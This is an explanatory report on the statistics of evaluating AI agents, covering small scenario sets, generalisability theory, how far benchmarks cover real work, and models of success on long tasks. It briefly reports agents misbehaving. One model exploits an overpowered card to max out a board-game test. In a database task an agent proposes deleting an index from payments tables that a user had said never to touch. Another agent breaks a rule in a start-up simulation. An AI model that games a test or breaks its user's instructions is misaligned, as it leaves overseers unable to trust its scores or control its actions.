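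A larger sample can even make the problem worse by narrowing the range around a biased estimate. Suppose a set overstates an agent's success rate by 10 points because its instructions are unusually clear. In the GPT-5 example, a 95% range from 20 tasks with ten runs each extends about 18 points either way, so it usually still includes the true rate. With 200 tasks, the range extends only 7 points and usually misses it.

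Surveys of Covid-19 vaccination show that a large sample can still give an inaccurate estimate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two American surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents. Both persistently overestimated vaccination compared with official figures, and the larger one's error bars were so small that they had almost no chance of including the true rate. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents a week was about as accurate as a random sample of two people, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

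These researchers had official vaccination records to compare with, but people who test agents often have no list of real tasks to show which situations a scenario set has left out.

### What generalisability theory adds

Psychologists face similar problems when they design exams. They can use generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, to estimate how far a score would hold up under other conditions that the examiner considers equally acceptable. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, researchers first decide what they want to measure and which conditions the result should cover. Each condition that can vary, such as the task, the occasion or the examiner, is called a facet. Researchers then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from combinations of facets.

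For agents that attempt the same tasks and receive grades from the same judges, the main terms are:

G = V_agent / (V_agent + V_agent×task/n_tasks + V_agent×judge/n_judges + …)

V_agent is the variance that reflects real differences between agents. V_agent×task is large if different agents are good at different tasks, and V_agent×judge is large if different judges favour different agents. The coefficient G is close to 1 if the agents would keep their ranking under other acceptable conditions. A task that is equally hard for every agent doesn't affect the ranking, but it affects the estimated success rate. This is another reason a test can rank agents well without showing how often they fail.

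*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to practical exams. In one, two examiners watched 150 Marine riflemen perform 35 tasks, such as setting up a helicopter landing zone and giving CPR. The choice of examiner hardly mattered, but 55% of the variation in scores came from riflemen doing well on some tasks and badly on others. Reaching a coefficient of 0.8, a common threshold, would take about 35 tasks for the riflemen, 17 for Navy machinists and 8 for a Californian school science test.

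Shavelson and colleagues also considered making the tasks more alike, which reduces the variation between them, but warned that this could make the tasks less representative of the subject. The same trade-off applies to scenarios from one template.

A re-analysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, corrected part of the explanation. Exams usually give each task only once, so a low score could reflect a student's weakness at that task or just a bad day. Some of the apparent variation between tasks was actually variation between occasions. Researchers who run an agent once per task have the same problem but can solve it more easily, because an agent can repeat the task with no memory of its first attempt.

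These figures don't give a universal minimum number of tasks. In *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, the choice of case accounted for no more than about 2% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation came from the individual items that examiners marked within each case, so adding items helped more than adding cases.

The theory is most useful for finding errors that extra tasks cannot reduce. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. With only one judge, adding questions does not reduce V_agent×judge. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, this kept the coefficient below 0.80 for a single judge from a group of six current models. Comparing answers in pairs almost removed the problem, but it introduced a bias towards whichever answer came first.

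The same reasoning applies to a scenario set with only one simulated customer or one scaffold. A thousand scenarios with the same simulated customer still test how well the agent deals with that one customer. Published papers often leave out the details needed to check for such problems. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

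### The Concordia contest

Small sets are especially unreliable when developers use them to improve their agents. Suppose a team runs 20 equally good versions of an agent once each on the same 20 scenarios and keeps the version with the best score. With the run-to-run variation in the GPT-5 example, that score would be about 12 points too high on average. Developers can also tune an agent to details that matter only in those scenarios.

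A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tried to prevent this. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents deal with other characters. The contest had five settings, including haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub and deciding whether to strike. All 25 teams wrote scaffolds for the same model, Gemma 2, which is small by today's standards. They could practise on public development scenarios, but the organisers kept 14 others secret for the final evaluation.

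Several entrants said their agents scored "markedly higher" on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. On the final scenarios, agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios. The evidence is limited, because it comes from entrants' reports and the paper doesn't give the size of the drop in performance. Some of the final scenarios also included uncooperative characters, so they may simply have been harder.

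If overfitting was the cause, the result is especially worrying because the development and final scenarios used the same five settings and differed mainly in time, place and characters. Agents that struggle with such changes may do even worse in a new type of situation. The 14 final scenarios can't show how much worse, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios cover "only a slice" of the situations in which agents might have to cooperate.

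Keeping some scenarios secret makes a score more trustworthy, even if the set is small. METR also separates tuning from measurement. It chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then measures results on a larger set of other tasks.

### Claims that a small set can support

A small set of scenarios can show that a behaviour exists, as the collapse of the simulated vending business did. One such run can also refute a claim that an agent never behaves that way. But researchers have to read the log and the instructions to confirm that the agent was at fault, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's broken rule in the start-up simulation showed.

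A small set can also test a controlled change, such as a new sentence in the prompt. Running both versions on the same scenarios removes much of the variation between tasks, as Miller shows. If two versions have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and their scores have a correlation of r across scenarios, then:

Standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With 20 tasks, as in the GPT-5 example, and ten runs per task, the standard error of the difference between the two versions would be about 13 points if they ran on different tasks. It would be about 5 points if they ran on the same tasks and their true success rates on those tasks had a correlation of 0.9. A standard error of 5 points is small enough to detect a large effect, such as that of the stronger prompt in the investment simulation, but too large to detect an improvement of two points. The size of the effect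 may also be different in other scenarios.

A rough answer is enough for many decisions. Twenty independent scenarios can show whether an agent fails often, because a perfect record is about 450 times as likely with a failure rate of 5% as with a rate of 30%. Kaur (2026) makes a similar case for safety benchmarks of modest size in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For example, 138 clean results double the odds that a model produces harmful output 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, but even 520 clean results raise the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only about 30%.

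A few well-designed scenarios can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary ones. Kaur imagines a test that exposes a fault in 90% of cases if the model has it, and raises a false alarm in only 10% of cases if it doesn't. One clean result from this test is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But researchers need to know both percentages, and they can learn them only by trying the test on models they already know to be faulty or sound.

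Perhaps the best argument for small sets is that researchers can check every scenario and read every log. Adding more tasks reduces sampling error but not the error from faulty tasks, and OpenAI found faults in a large share of the tasks it audited. Twenty carefully checked scenarios can be better evidence than 500 unchecked ones, as long as nobody treats the result as a precise success rate.

### Claims that need other evidence

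A small set of scenarios can't show by itself how often an agent fails in real use, because that rate depends on how common each situation is as well as on how the agent handles it. Suppose an agent fails in 40% of scenarios that researchers wrote to provoke failures. If such situations make up one in every 1,000 real tasks, they add only 0.04 percentage points to its overall failure rate. A set that leaves out a common problem, such as outdated files, may instead make the agent look much more reliable than it is.

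A small set of scenarios also can't rule out rare failures. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of passing 20 scenarios without a mistake. If a company gives it 10,000 tasks a day, it will fail about ten of them. Measuring high reliability is difficult even with much larger suites. METR doesn't report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

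Whether an agent stays stable over long tasks is even harder to establish. The agent starts afresh in each short scenario, so mistakes and changes of aim have little time to build up. Even METR's suite has too few very long tasks to measure the strongest agents reliably. A single long trial can reveal a problem, but not how often it occurs.

Testing a long task in pieces helps only if researchers know how the pieces fit together. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own computer infrastructure. Suppose the task has four stages, and an agent fails all ten attempts at each. The researchers calculated how many attempts the agent could make in a longer campaign before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

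The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but the same test results support a limit of only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent never gets better at any stage than it was during the test, which cannot be checked from the test results. Agents that save files and notes between attempts can often keep their progress, so the limit of 10 may be more realistic.

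## How much of real work do current benchmarks cover?

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much human work agent benchmarks cover. It uses O\*NET, a government database that describes about a thousand US occupations and the tasks and activities each involves. The study includes 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Each benchmark had to put an agent in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and have at least some tasks that correspond to real work.

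### Matching tasks to jobs and activities

Wang and colleagues sorted work by occupation and by activity. Their domain taxonomy has 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, which divide into occupations, such as accountant, and then into tasks, such as preparing journal entries. Their skill taxonomy sorts 41 activities that recur across jobs into four broad groups (taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others and work output).

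GPT-5 read the instructions for each benchmark task and picked every category that applied. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

Coverage = categories with at least one task / all categories in the taxonomy

Mapping every task would have been expensive, so the researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until the growth in coverage fell below a threshold of 0.1. This left 10,288 tasks. To test this stopping rule, they shuffled each sample 500 times and reapplied it. For WebShop, in which agents buy products from a simulated online shop, sampling stopped after an average of 14 tasks because the tasks are so alike. For TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, sampling continued through all 175. But the shuffles used only tasks already in the sample, so they can't show whether the thousands of unsampled tasks included a rare kind of work.

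People then checked GPT-5's choices. The main text of the paper describes two annotators, 90 tasks, and agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The appendix describes three annotators, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. In both versions, the annotators graded the model's answers rather than sorting the tasks themselves, which probably raised the agreement.

### What the 43 benchmarks cover

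Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families in the domain taxonomy (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill taxonomy (85.4%). Skill coverage is higher because a task in one job can involve many common activities, such as finding information and analysing data.

Single benchmarks cover much less, and size is a poor guide to how much:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Tasks | Job families (of 23) | Activities (of 41) |
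|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce professional work, such as reports | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| GAIA | Answer questions using web search and other tools | 466 | 11 | 11 |
| ColBench | Write code and design web pages with a simulated user | 20,020 | 10 | 20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Do office and technical work in a simulated firm | 175 | 7 | 23 |
| SWE-bench | Repair Python projects | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
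| WebShop | Buy products online | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |

The tasks are also very unevenly spread. By far the most are in the computer and mathematical family, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4% of benchmark examples, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of its tasks are digital. Architecture and engineering (71% digital) accounts for 0.7%, and legal work (70% digital) for 0.3%. So the neglected fields include many that software agents could plausibly work in, as well as physical jobs they can't do.

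Benchmarks concentrate on two work activities, getting information and working with computers, and give little attention to interacting with others. Wang and colleagues note that the two activities account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. But these shares are at or above the average of about 2.4%, because the method divides all employment among 41 activities according to how important each is in each job. An activity can therefore have a small share even if it is widespread, and almost everyone with a job needs to get information. The neglect of interacting with others is stronger evidence of a gap in coverage, because it affects a whole group of activities.

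### What the coverage figure can't show

A single task is enough to make a job family count as covered. Imagine a suite with 988 programming tasks and one task from each of 12 other families. It would cover 13 of the 23 families, exactly as many as the 43 real benchmarks together. A measure of overlap would expose the imbalance:

Overlap = Σ min(share of tasks in family d, share of employment in family d)

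This measure is 100% if the tasks are distributed the same way as employment. For the imaginary suite, computing contributes 7.6 points and the other 12 families contribute 0.1 points each, for a total of 8.8%. Wang and colleagues address the problem by reporting the distribution of tasks alongside coverage, and anyone who quotes the 56.5% should do the same.

Some tasks could also belong to several families. One of the paper's examples, "build a music recommendation system", could count as media work because of its subject or as computing because it requires programming. Annotators and GPT-5 disagreed mostly about tasks from ColBench and GAIA, two of the benchmarks with the highest domain coverage, so vague instructions may partly explain their high coverage. An error rate of around 10% has little effect on the finding that computing dominates, but it makes the 0.3% figure for legal work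 much less certain, since a few misplaced tasks could double or halve it.

The distribution also depends on how many tasks each benchmark contributed. ColBench supplied 860 of the sampled tasks and GDPval 220, while the Remote Labor Index, which consists of paid freelance projects, supplied only nine. Counting tasks therefore gives more weight to benchmarks whose tasks are cheap to produce, and it doesn't reflect which benchmarks developers focus on most.

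O\*NET lists American jobs, including a lot of physical work, so 56.5% may understate how much of the work available to software agents the benchmarks cover. But the list omits work that agents may do but that nobody is currently paid to do, such as reading every log file a company produces. Employment is also the wrong standard for some claims. A software company that wants an agent to repair its code needs a suite that matches its own code, even if the suite covers no other industry.

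Coverage does not depend on how long a task is or how serious a mistake would be. Looking up a clause in a contract and managing a lawsuit for a year would both count as legal work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a task can be relevant to a job without representing it, and they describe the tasks in ColBench, which has broad coverage, as simplified fragments of real work. They measured complexity separately by dividing agents' recorded runs into meaningful steps, and found that most tasks outside computing, business and office work involved six steps or fewer. So even where a job family counts as covered, there may be little evidence about whether an agent can stay coherent through a long piece of work in that field.

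### Why programming dominates

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience". Researchers prefer tasks that they can describe fully in writing and check automatically. Software repair tasks meet both conditions with little extra work, since the repairs in SWE-bench already came with bug reports and tests.

Legal work is hard to benchmark, because testing whether an agent can draft a good contract requires paying lawyers to write the tasks and probably to grade the results. Management is harder still, because its goals are often ambiguous and it may take months to learn whether a decision was right. Testing how an agent deals with people requires either real people, who are expensive, or simulated ones, in which case the agent's score can depend on which model simulates them.

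The tasks missing from benchmarks aren't a random selection. Benchmarks also influence what developers train their agents to do, so agents have probably had more practice at the kinds of work that benchmarks include. Both are reasons to expect agents to do worse on omitted work, but they don't prove it. Much of that work, such as writing a polite reply to a supplier, is easy for current models. Programming ability may also help with other work, because an agent can write a program to analyse a budget or sort through legal documents.

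### Gaps within software engineering

Coding has the most benchmarks of any field, but even these cover less than their descriptions suggest. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine coding benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used in their reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It compares the ability each benchmark is supposed to measure with how the benchmark is scored.

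Only two of the nine benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, came with an explicit statement of the ability being measured. For six others, one of the researchers inferred it from the task descriptions, with help from a language model. The ninth didn't have enough documentation to analyse. Seven of the other eight report a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the benchmark's criteria. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, reports how many of a web application's intended functions work.

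A pass rate can be good evidence that an agent writes working code, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can work out what a customer needs, design a large system, review a colleague's changes or keep old software running. Berndt and colleagues call such gaps construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test samples only part of the ability it is named after. They don't claim that any of the benchmarks is invalid. They looked at what each one reports and did not check how its creators had validated it.

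Two of the benchmarks measure more than a pass rate. FrontierCode, for example, uses criteria that include the quality of the agent's tests and whether its code follows the project's conventions. Criteria like these could catch the duplicated function in the requests repair, which the hidden tests missed. However, a language model makes some of these judgements, and Berndt and colleagues point out that somebody still needs to check that its scores reflect real quality.

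They also found that few benchmarks label their tasks in ways that would help users. Of the seven whose data they could examine, four state the programming language of each task and two report its difficulty. With such labels, a user can adjust a score to suit a different mix of work:

Expected success = Σ (share of the user's work in category d × success rate in category d)

Suppose an agent solves 60% of Python tasks and 30% of C++ tasks. On a benchmark that is 90% Python, it scores 57%. A company whose work is half Python and half C++ should expect about 45%, if its tasks are otherwise similar. This correction is impossible if the benchmark contains no C++, because there is then no C++ success rate to reweight.

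### Abilities that familiar tests omit

Some gaps don't show up in a list of jobs or activities. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that most computer-use benchmarks rely on popular applications and simple tasks. Its benchmark, GauntletBench, has 20 tasks in each of five less familiar web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks depend heavily on vision, requiring an agent to follow events over time, understand diagrams and reason about objects in three dimensions.

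When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the tasks, while people with no expertise in the applications succeeded on more than 80%. Even with only 100 tasks, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that does well in a browser or an office program can fail in a different program that an untrained person can use.

The result doesn't show how often such failures would occur at work. Vysotskyi and colleagues looked for weaknesses by testing abilities they thought other tests neglected, rather than sampling what people do on computers. Outside the test, an agent might be able to avoid some visual work, for instance by writing a script to edit a video. Stronger models have also appeared since June.

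Most benchmarks also can't measure whether an agent learns from practice, because it starts each task afresh. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests this by having models play a complex board game repeatedly. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence in July that they improved. By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. This exposed a validity problem in the test, because the model was exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

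### The case for narrow benchmarks

These gaps would matter less if an agent's results on one kind of task predicted its results on others well, and there is considerable evidence that they do. When Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, the median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings are unrelated.) If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two randomly chosen models does better on one benchmark also does better on the other about 75% of the time, compared with about 80% for a correlation of 0.79.

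Researchers can summarise this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first such sum captured about half of the variance, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. On other sets of benchmarks, one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 90% in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analysed 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer notes that a single factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human intelligence tests.

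Epoch AI considers two explanations for why models improve at many kinds of task together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes models better at everything, so a coding benchmark would help predict performance on legal research. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores could look much the same in both worlds.

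For example, suppose that coding and legal research are unrelated abilities, and that developers improve both between 2024 and 2026. Four models from 2024 score (10, 10), (10, 30), (30, 10) and (30, 30) on the two abilities, and four models from 2026 score (70, 70), (70, 90), (90, 70) and (90, 90). The correlation between the two abilities is zero among models from the same year, but 0.9 across all eight models, so the first principal component captures (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95%, of the variance.

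Real datasets have the same weakness. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmark scores. Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by grouping models by release date. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variance in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers had begun to specialise in reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

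Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. It has positive weights for several agent benchmarks, including TheAgentCompany and OSWorld, and negative weights for visual tests and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI sees it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The imbalance may be shrinking, since Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

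### What a shared factor can predict

A shared factor is most useful for ranking agents. If one agent is far ahead of another on many benchmarks, it will probably be ahead on the next one, even if the tasks are new. A buyer choosing between a current model and one from two years ago hardly needs a separate test for each department. The factor helps less with two leading models released in the same month, which may differ mainly in their specialities.

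It doesn't predict how often an agent will succeed at a new kind of work. The reason is clear from the formula in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which explains how the group combines benchmark scores into an index:

Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. If α is 1 and a model's capability is 3, its predicted score is 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 but 12% on one with a difficulty of 5. Other benchmarks can be used to estimate C, but estimating D for management or legal work requires testing models on that work. Even if GauntletBench ranked agents in exactly the same order as the index, the best agent would still have failed four out of five tasks.

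The difficulty of a task for people is no substitute, because the index reflects what is hard for AI models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and found a single general factor across 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests adapted from psychology. In one, the player searches eight boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one. On the easy picture version, people averaged 0.96 out of 1 without a record of their moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a full record but averaged 0.41 over three attempts under identical conditions, and its scores varied widely. Scores on the new tests still correlated with scores on standard benchmarks, so a general factor doesn't rule out failures on tasks that people find easy.

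The factor also describes only the benchmarks used to calculate it, which come from the same uneven supply that Wang and colleagues mapped. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to calculate a score for cybersecurity, because its general collection had almost none in that field. Krakauer's 90% comes from five sets of questions and short programming exercises, none of which require an agent to pursue one goal over hundreds of actions.

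## Does success on short tasks predict success on long ones?

Suppose an agent gets 99% of single steps right, and a task requires N steps in a row. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability pᴺ, where p is its success rate per step. For 100 steps:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this formula as a baseline and notes that the success rate falls below half at 69 steps.

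Small improvements in p, the chance of completing each step correctly, therefore matter a great deal on long tasks. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps an agent can complete half the time, from about 69 to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for this reason, short benchmarks can make progress seem to slow down.

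The same arithmetic magnifies measurement errors. A test of 1,000 independent steps would measure a 99% success rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 98.4% and 99.6%. For a task of 100 steps, those two rates predict success 20% and 67% of the time. Even if the formula were exactly right, a test of short tasks would have to include a very large number of them to predict success on a long task with much precision.

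### The half-life model

Real steps differ in size, so it isn't obvious what to count. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), measured a task by the time a person would need for it, and assumed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of that time. Let S(t) be the agent's chance of getting through t minutes of work without failing, and let h be its failure rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate. Then:

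dS/dt = −h × S, so S(t) = e^(−ht)

If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, then S(T) = 0.5 and h = ln 2 / T. This gives:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

The same formula describes radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon, which completes one-hour tasks half the time, should complete 25% of two-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't produce two days of work just by doing it twice.

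The formula also predicts the agent's horizon at other success rates. It succeeds with probability p on tasks of length:

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Under Ord's model, an agent that completes tasks of length T half the time would complete tasks of length 0.32 × T 80% of the time. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, that is about 19 minutes, and for a 99% success rate the length falls to 52 seconds. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.25, and Ord considered its difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error.

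Hamilton (2026) then tested whether the failure rate is really constant by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It adds one parameter, k, to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these results, Ord gives up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and puts the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6.

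The change makes a large difference to predictions. Here are the success rates for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Task length | Half-life model (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The half-life model is too pessimistic about tasks longer than the horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. The Weibull curve may also be wrong. Hamilton found that it fits the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, but the two give very different estimates at high success rates. According to Ord, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is one-twentieth of METR's.

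### Why the curves don't show what happens within a task

A value of k below 1 seems to mean that agents become more reliable as they work. It could instead come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in his original essay.

When a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, a single curve fitted to the results can make the failure rate appear to fall over time, even if it is constant within each task. For example, half the tasks might be easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. An agent would then complete 92% of the easy one-hour tasks and 25% of the hard ones, for an average of 58%. If the half-life model held for the whole set, the average would fall to 12% for four-hour tasks. It would actually be 36%, because the agent would still complete 71% of the easy ones. Mixing people of different abilities has the same effect, which may explain part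 of the low k for humans.

Correcting for this mixture can reverse the result. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses an anonymous paper that used repeated runs on METR's tasks to estimate how much the tasks differ in difficulty. After the correction, k was above 1, which means agents became more likely to fail as a task went on. However, the correction assumes that difficulty doesn't change with length, and METR's data can't confirm this. The two-hour tasks in METR's suite are different tasks from the one-hour ones, and may be harder in ways other than length.

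To find out what length does by itself, researchers have to lengthen the same task or examine runs step by step.

### Recovery and lasting errors

The formula pᴺ assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail, but agents often correct their mistakes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a manual analysis of successful runs on 36 tasks. In 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on how the agent was trained, the agent made an error, noticed it and repaired it.

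*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a model in which agents can recover from errors. In its illustrative example, a run without errors has a 3% chance of acquiring one at each step. A run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good and some chance of recovering. Otherwise, it continues with the error. If the agent can't recover, only 5% of 100-step runs end without an error. With a 20% chance of recovery at each step, about 53% do, and with a 50% chance, about 73% do. Halving the rate of new errors without any recovery would raise the share from 5% to only 22%. Short tasks reveal little about an agent's ability to recover, because they have few steps in which an error can do damage or the agent can undo it.

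Errors that persist have the opposite effect. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that, in software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Of the runs with at least one mistake, 69.5% never solved the task.

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks produce more errors at every step. Sinha and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by giving models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that only the execution could go wrong. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. Agents in the investment simulation also seemed to copy their earlier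 behaviour when they drifted from their goal.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends largely on whether it can tell that something is wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected a command, but they forgot details without a reminder. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied office-style work across several applications, where the most harmful mistakes were bad decisions that triggered no error message. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step. The study also let agents continue from the middle of their own failed runs without a hint. GPT 5.5 rescued 21.7% of these runs and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. These rates are probably lower than the agents' overall rate of recovery, because the test included only runs that had already failed.

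The requests bug was a favourable case for recovery because the agent could run a script and see at once whether its repair worked. An agent that puts the wrong exchange rate in a budget gets no such signal, and every total it calculates afterwards will look normal.

Extra time doesn't guarantee recovery either. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, told agents to keep working whenever they tried to stop. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Agents given a larger budget failed some problems they had solved with a smaller one. Each budget had a fresh run, so some of these reversals were luck, but the researchers also attribute them to the growing history interfering with the agent's original reasoning.

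### Lengthening tasks on purpose

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a set of tasks that come in increasing lengths, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* They measure a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions.

They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task, such as permission checks in an operating system or extra filters in a database query. Breadth extension joins several separate tasks into one. The length of the combined task is:

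H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₛ + ε

Here H₁ to Hₛ are the lengths of the s original tasks, and ε is the extra work of coordinating them. For a simulated robot that stacks cubes and then moves a sphere, ε might include checking that the cubes are still in place.

Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 trajectories in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old, with three runs per task set. Success generally declined gradually as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. On websites, the drop came after tasks were extended only slightly, and robots did badly almost immediately. With operating systems and databases, it came later. Outside robotics, the clear gap between the two models on shorter tasks nearly disappeared after the drop.

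If the failure rate per step were constant, success would follow pᴺ. Each added step would remove the same fraction of the remaining successes, so the largest losses in percentage points would come at the start. The gradual decline followed by a collapse suggests instead that the failure rate per step rises as the task grows. But depth extension may add conditions and nested goals, which make a task more complicated as well as longer. Breadth extension is a cleaner test of length, since each part also exists as a separate task.

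The researchers also had a language model sort the failures into seven types. They conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. In one example of what they call catastrophic forgetting, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments tables in a database. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index from those tables, although the instruction is still in its context. The main breakdown of failures is by domain rather than task length, so it is stronger evidence that planning and memory failures are common than that they become dominant as tasks get longer.

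There is little evidence that the automated labels are accurate. Two experts labelled 40 failed trajectories and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model reached 0.84 with one human annotator, also on 40 trajectories. With seven types of failure and four domains, that is fewer than two trajectories per combination on average. And because the two experts often disagreed, the model's agreement with one person doesn't show that its labels are right.

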